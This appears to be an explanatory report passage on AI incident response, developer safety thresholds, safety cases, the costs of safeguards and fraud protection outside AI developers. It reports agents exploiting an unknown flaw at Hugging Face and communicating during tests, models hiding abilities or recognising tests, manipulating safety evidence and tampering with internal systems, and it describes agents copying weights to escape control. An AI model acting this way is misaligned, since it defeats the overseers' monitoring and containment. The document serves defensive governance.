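The most detailed official advice of this kind is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's term for advanced AI. The agencies arrange ten voluntary practices in five stages.

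| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public |

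Most of the technical controls apply regardless of why an agent misbehaves. The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access they need, run them on single-use machines where possible, and limit their connections to approved addresses, reached through a monitored gateway. The agencies single out any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored, since an agent would probably need such a channel to survive outside its developer's control.

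The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses. OpenAI assumed the opposite about its package service before the Hugging Face breach.

Several practices deal with shared weaknesses and human error. According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying only on AI to restrain AI. They want companies to have written shutdown policies, and executives to hear about the risks before deciding whether to pause or restart a project. Hoefer adds that the agencies also recommend keeping logs that are hard to tamper with and analyzing root causes. The recovery stage could have helped OpenAI, which restarted its tests before it understood that the agents were communicating.

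Nobody has yet measured whether developers follow the practices or whether the practices work. The agencies recommend scoring the severity of incidents but list severity scores as an area for future work. They wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, so the practices are less useful to a hospital or shop that only uses an agent. The agencies encourage outside audits, but critics cited by Johnson think developers already depend too much on a few small research groups, such as METR, and should use established security firms.

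### Thresholds set before harm occurs

Leading developers also try to choose safeguards before a danger appears. Their safety frameworks name abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections it would then need. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

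1. **Known chemical or biological weapons.** A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them. Anthropic plans to keep filters, access controls and security measures in place.
2. **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** A model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop them. Anthropic would apply the same protections to a wider range of uses.
3. **Sabotage.** A model has enough access and ability to greatly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic would publish the model's abilities, its own monitoring practices and the overall risk.
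4. **Automated research.** Models can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind has a similar system of "critical capability levels".

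A threshold is a prediction about which dangers will matter, so a framework can miss dangers for which it sets no threshold. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, although its models broke into real companies during tests in 2026. But a protection built for one danger can also guard against others. A developer that secures a model's weights for fear of biological attacks also protects them from thieves with other purposes.

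It can be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. One test for automated research is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, so that two years' progress takes one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from extra computing power and better methods combined, a year at the doubled rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. One day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not. Both statements can be true, but they leave some doubt about when the extra protections should begin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that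 the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Thresholds also give a company a reason not to admit that it has reached them. Anthropic used to imply that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. It dropped this in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused alone, less careful competitors would set the pace of development. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they accept that the old rule discouraged such admissions, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

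### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator makes an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so critics can see what they would have to disprove. Because the operator has to show that the platform is safe, the regulator doesn't have to predict how it might fail.

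*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make that an AI system is safe: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it would behave well even if it could cause one, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The first two arguments depend least on knowing why a model might misbehave, but developers must redo the first whenever models improve.

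Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes something close to a safety case for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Anthropic claims, partly from its experience with earlier models, that severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that its tests have missed, is "very unlikely". It claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist. Its argument about the most worrying unknown therefore relies heavily on such misalignment being absent.

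Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, models may hide their abilities better than it believes, or recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic also claims to have considered enough kinds of threat. This claim matters most for failures nobody has foreseen, and it is the hardest to support with evidence.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) how to allow for a mistake in the argument itself:

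total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if flawed)

Suppose a developer argues that the risk of disaster is one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Beyond a certain point, the developer gains more by having outsiders check the argument than by refining the estimate.

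A company may also come to trust its own safety paperwork even when it is wrong. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case, but it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. A review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard.

An AI system may even help write the safety case about itself. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. In its scaling policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind such assessments, and that developers must then consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. METR's review is a partial remedy, but Williams and Freund note that outside review is mandatory only under narrow conditions, which leaves Anthropic "grading its own homework".

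Developers can at least correct a safety case after incidents occur. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing incidents that involved its own models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

### What these safeguards cost and miss

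General safeguards cost money every day, and the failures they prevent are never seen. Srivastava and Sah suggest adding up the costs of automation, oversight and expected harm, then choosing the level of automation with the lowest total. This would justify more human checking in surgery, where mistakes are severe, than in film recommendations. The calculation requires a probability of failure, which nobody has for an unforeseen failure, so a company can only try several probabilities and see whether its decision changes.

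False alarms are a large part of the cost. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent actions a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If each of the 1,000 false alarms takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour days just to review them. Sidhu and colleagues expect this burden to grow as systems and their monitors multiply. Companies can reduce it by making the first response mild. If software pauses one agent for a few minutes while a person looks, a false alarm does little harm. If every alarm shut down a whole service, staff would soon switch the alarm off.

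Restrictions also make agents less useful. An agent that asks permission before every step saves its user little work, and users may respond by giving it a password that grants more access. Kovrr recommends asking for confirmation mainly before irreversible actions, and reports that companies find fewer such actions than they expect.

Some safeguards create new dangers. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Traders rushed to sell before the limit was reached, which pushed prices down faster, and the authorities suspended the rule within a week. A hospital that suddenly switches off a faulty AI system could likewise harm patients if its staff no longer know how to work without it. Fallback procedures and drills therefore matter as much as the ability to switch a system off.

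Harms that build slowly may never trigger an alarm. If a chatbot gradually makes lonely people more isolated, each conversation may look normal, and no spending limit or sandbox will help. Someone has to check outcomes on a schedule, for example by surveying users every year or comparing a lender's decisions across groups. A regulator or company could also approve a system for a fixed period and require new evidence before renewing it. Such checks miss anything they do not measure, but they do not need a sudden event to trigger them.

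Irreversible harm is the hardest case. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or someone has released a pathogen, stopping the system and restoring an earlier state can't undo the harm. Detection helps only if it picks up the preparations. Developers therefore have to rely on permissions, isolation, delays and confirmation, which work beforehand, and accept that these will sometimes block harmless work.

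### Protection outside the developer

In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues and sent the fraudsters about $25 million in 15 transfers. A rule that staff must confirm large payments by calling a known number could have stopped this whichever AI tool the criminals had used, and it would also work against tools that do not exist yet.

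A developer's filter can protect everyone its product might harm, but only from that product. Criminals can switch to an open-weight model and run it without a filter. Payment checks cover only one payment route, so fraudsters can ask for cryptocurrency or gift cards instead. A victim who believes she is in love with an actor may also tell the bank that she wants to pay. Delaying the payment by a day or two gives her relatives a chance to step in.

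Governments can give banks a reason to keep looking for new kinds of fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have usually had to refund up to £85,000 to customers whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both lose money if they miss a fraudulent payment, whatever method the fraudsters used.

Ordinary security measures also work against some AI-assisted attacks. In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign. According to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the attacker reportedly got into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. NSA (2026) also recommends basic security habits against AI-enhanced attacks. These measures do less against an agent that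 finds a previously unknown flaw, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

How much to rely on AI developers and how much on outside protections depends on whether people could recover from the first case. Banks can therefore provide much of the protection against fraud, whereas for pathogens it is more important that developers withhold dangerous help. Where both kinds of protection exist, they are unlikely to share many weaknesses, because a trick that gets past a chatbot's filter does not also deceive a company's finance staff over the phone.

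However, resilience is slow to build. A developer can update a filter for all its customers overnight, but payment checks and better passwords require millions of organisations to act. Multi-factor authentication had been widely available for more than a decade when the February 2026 attacker found devices without it.
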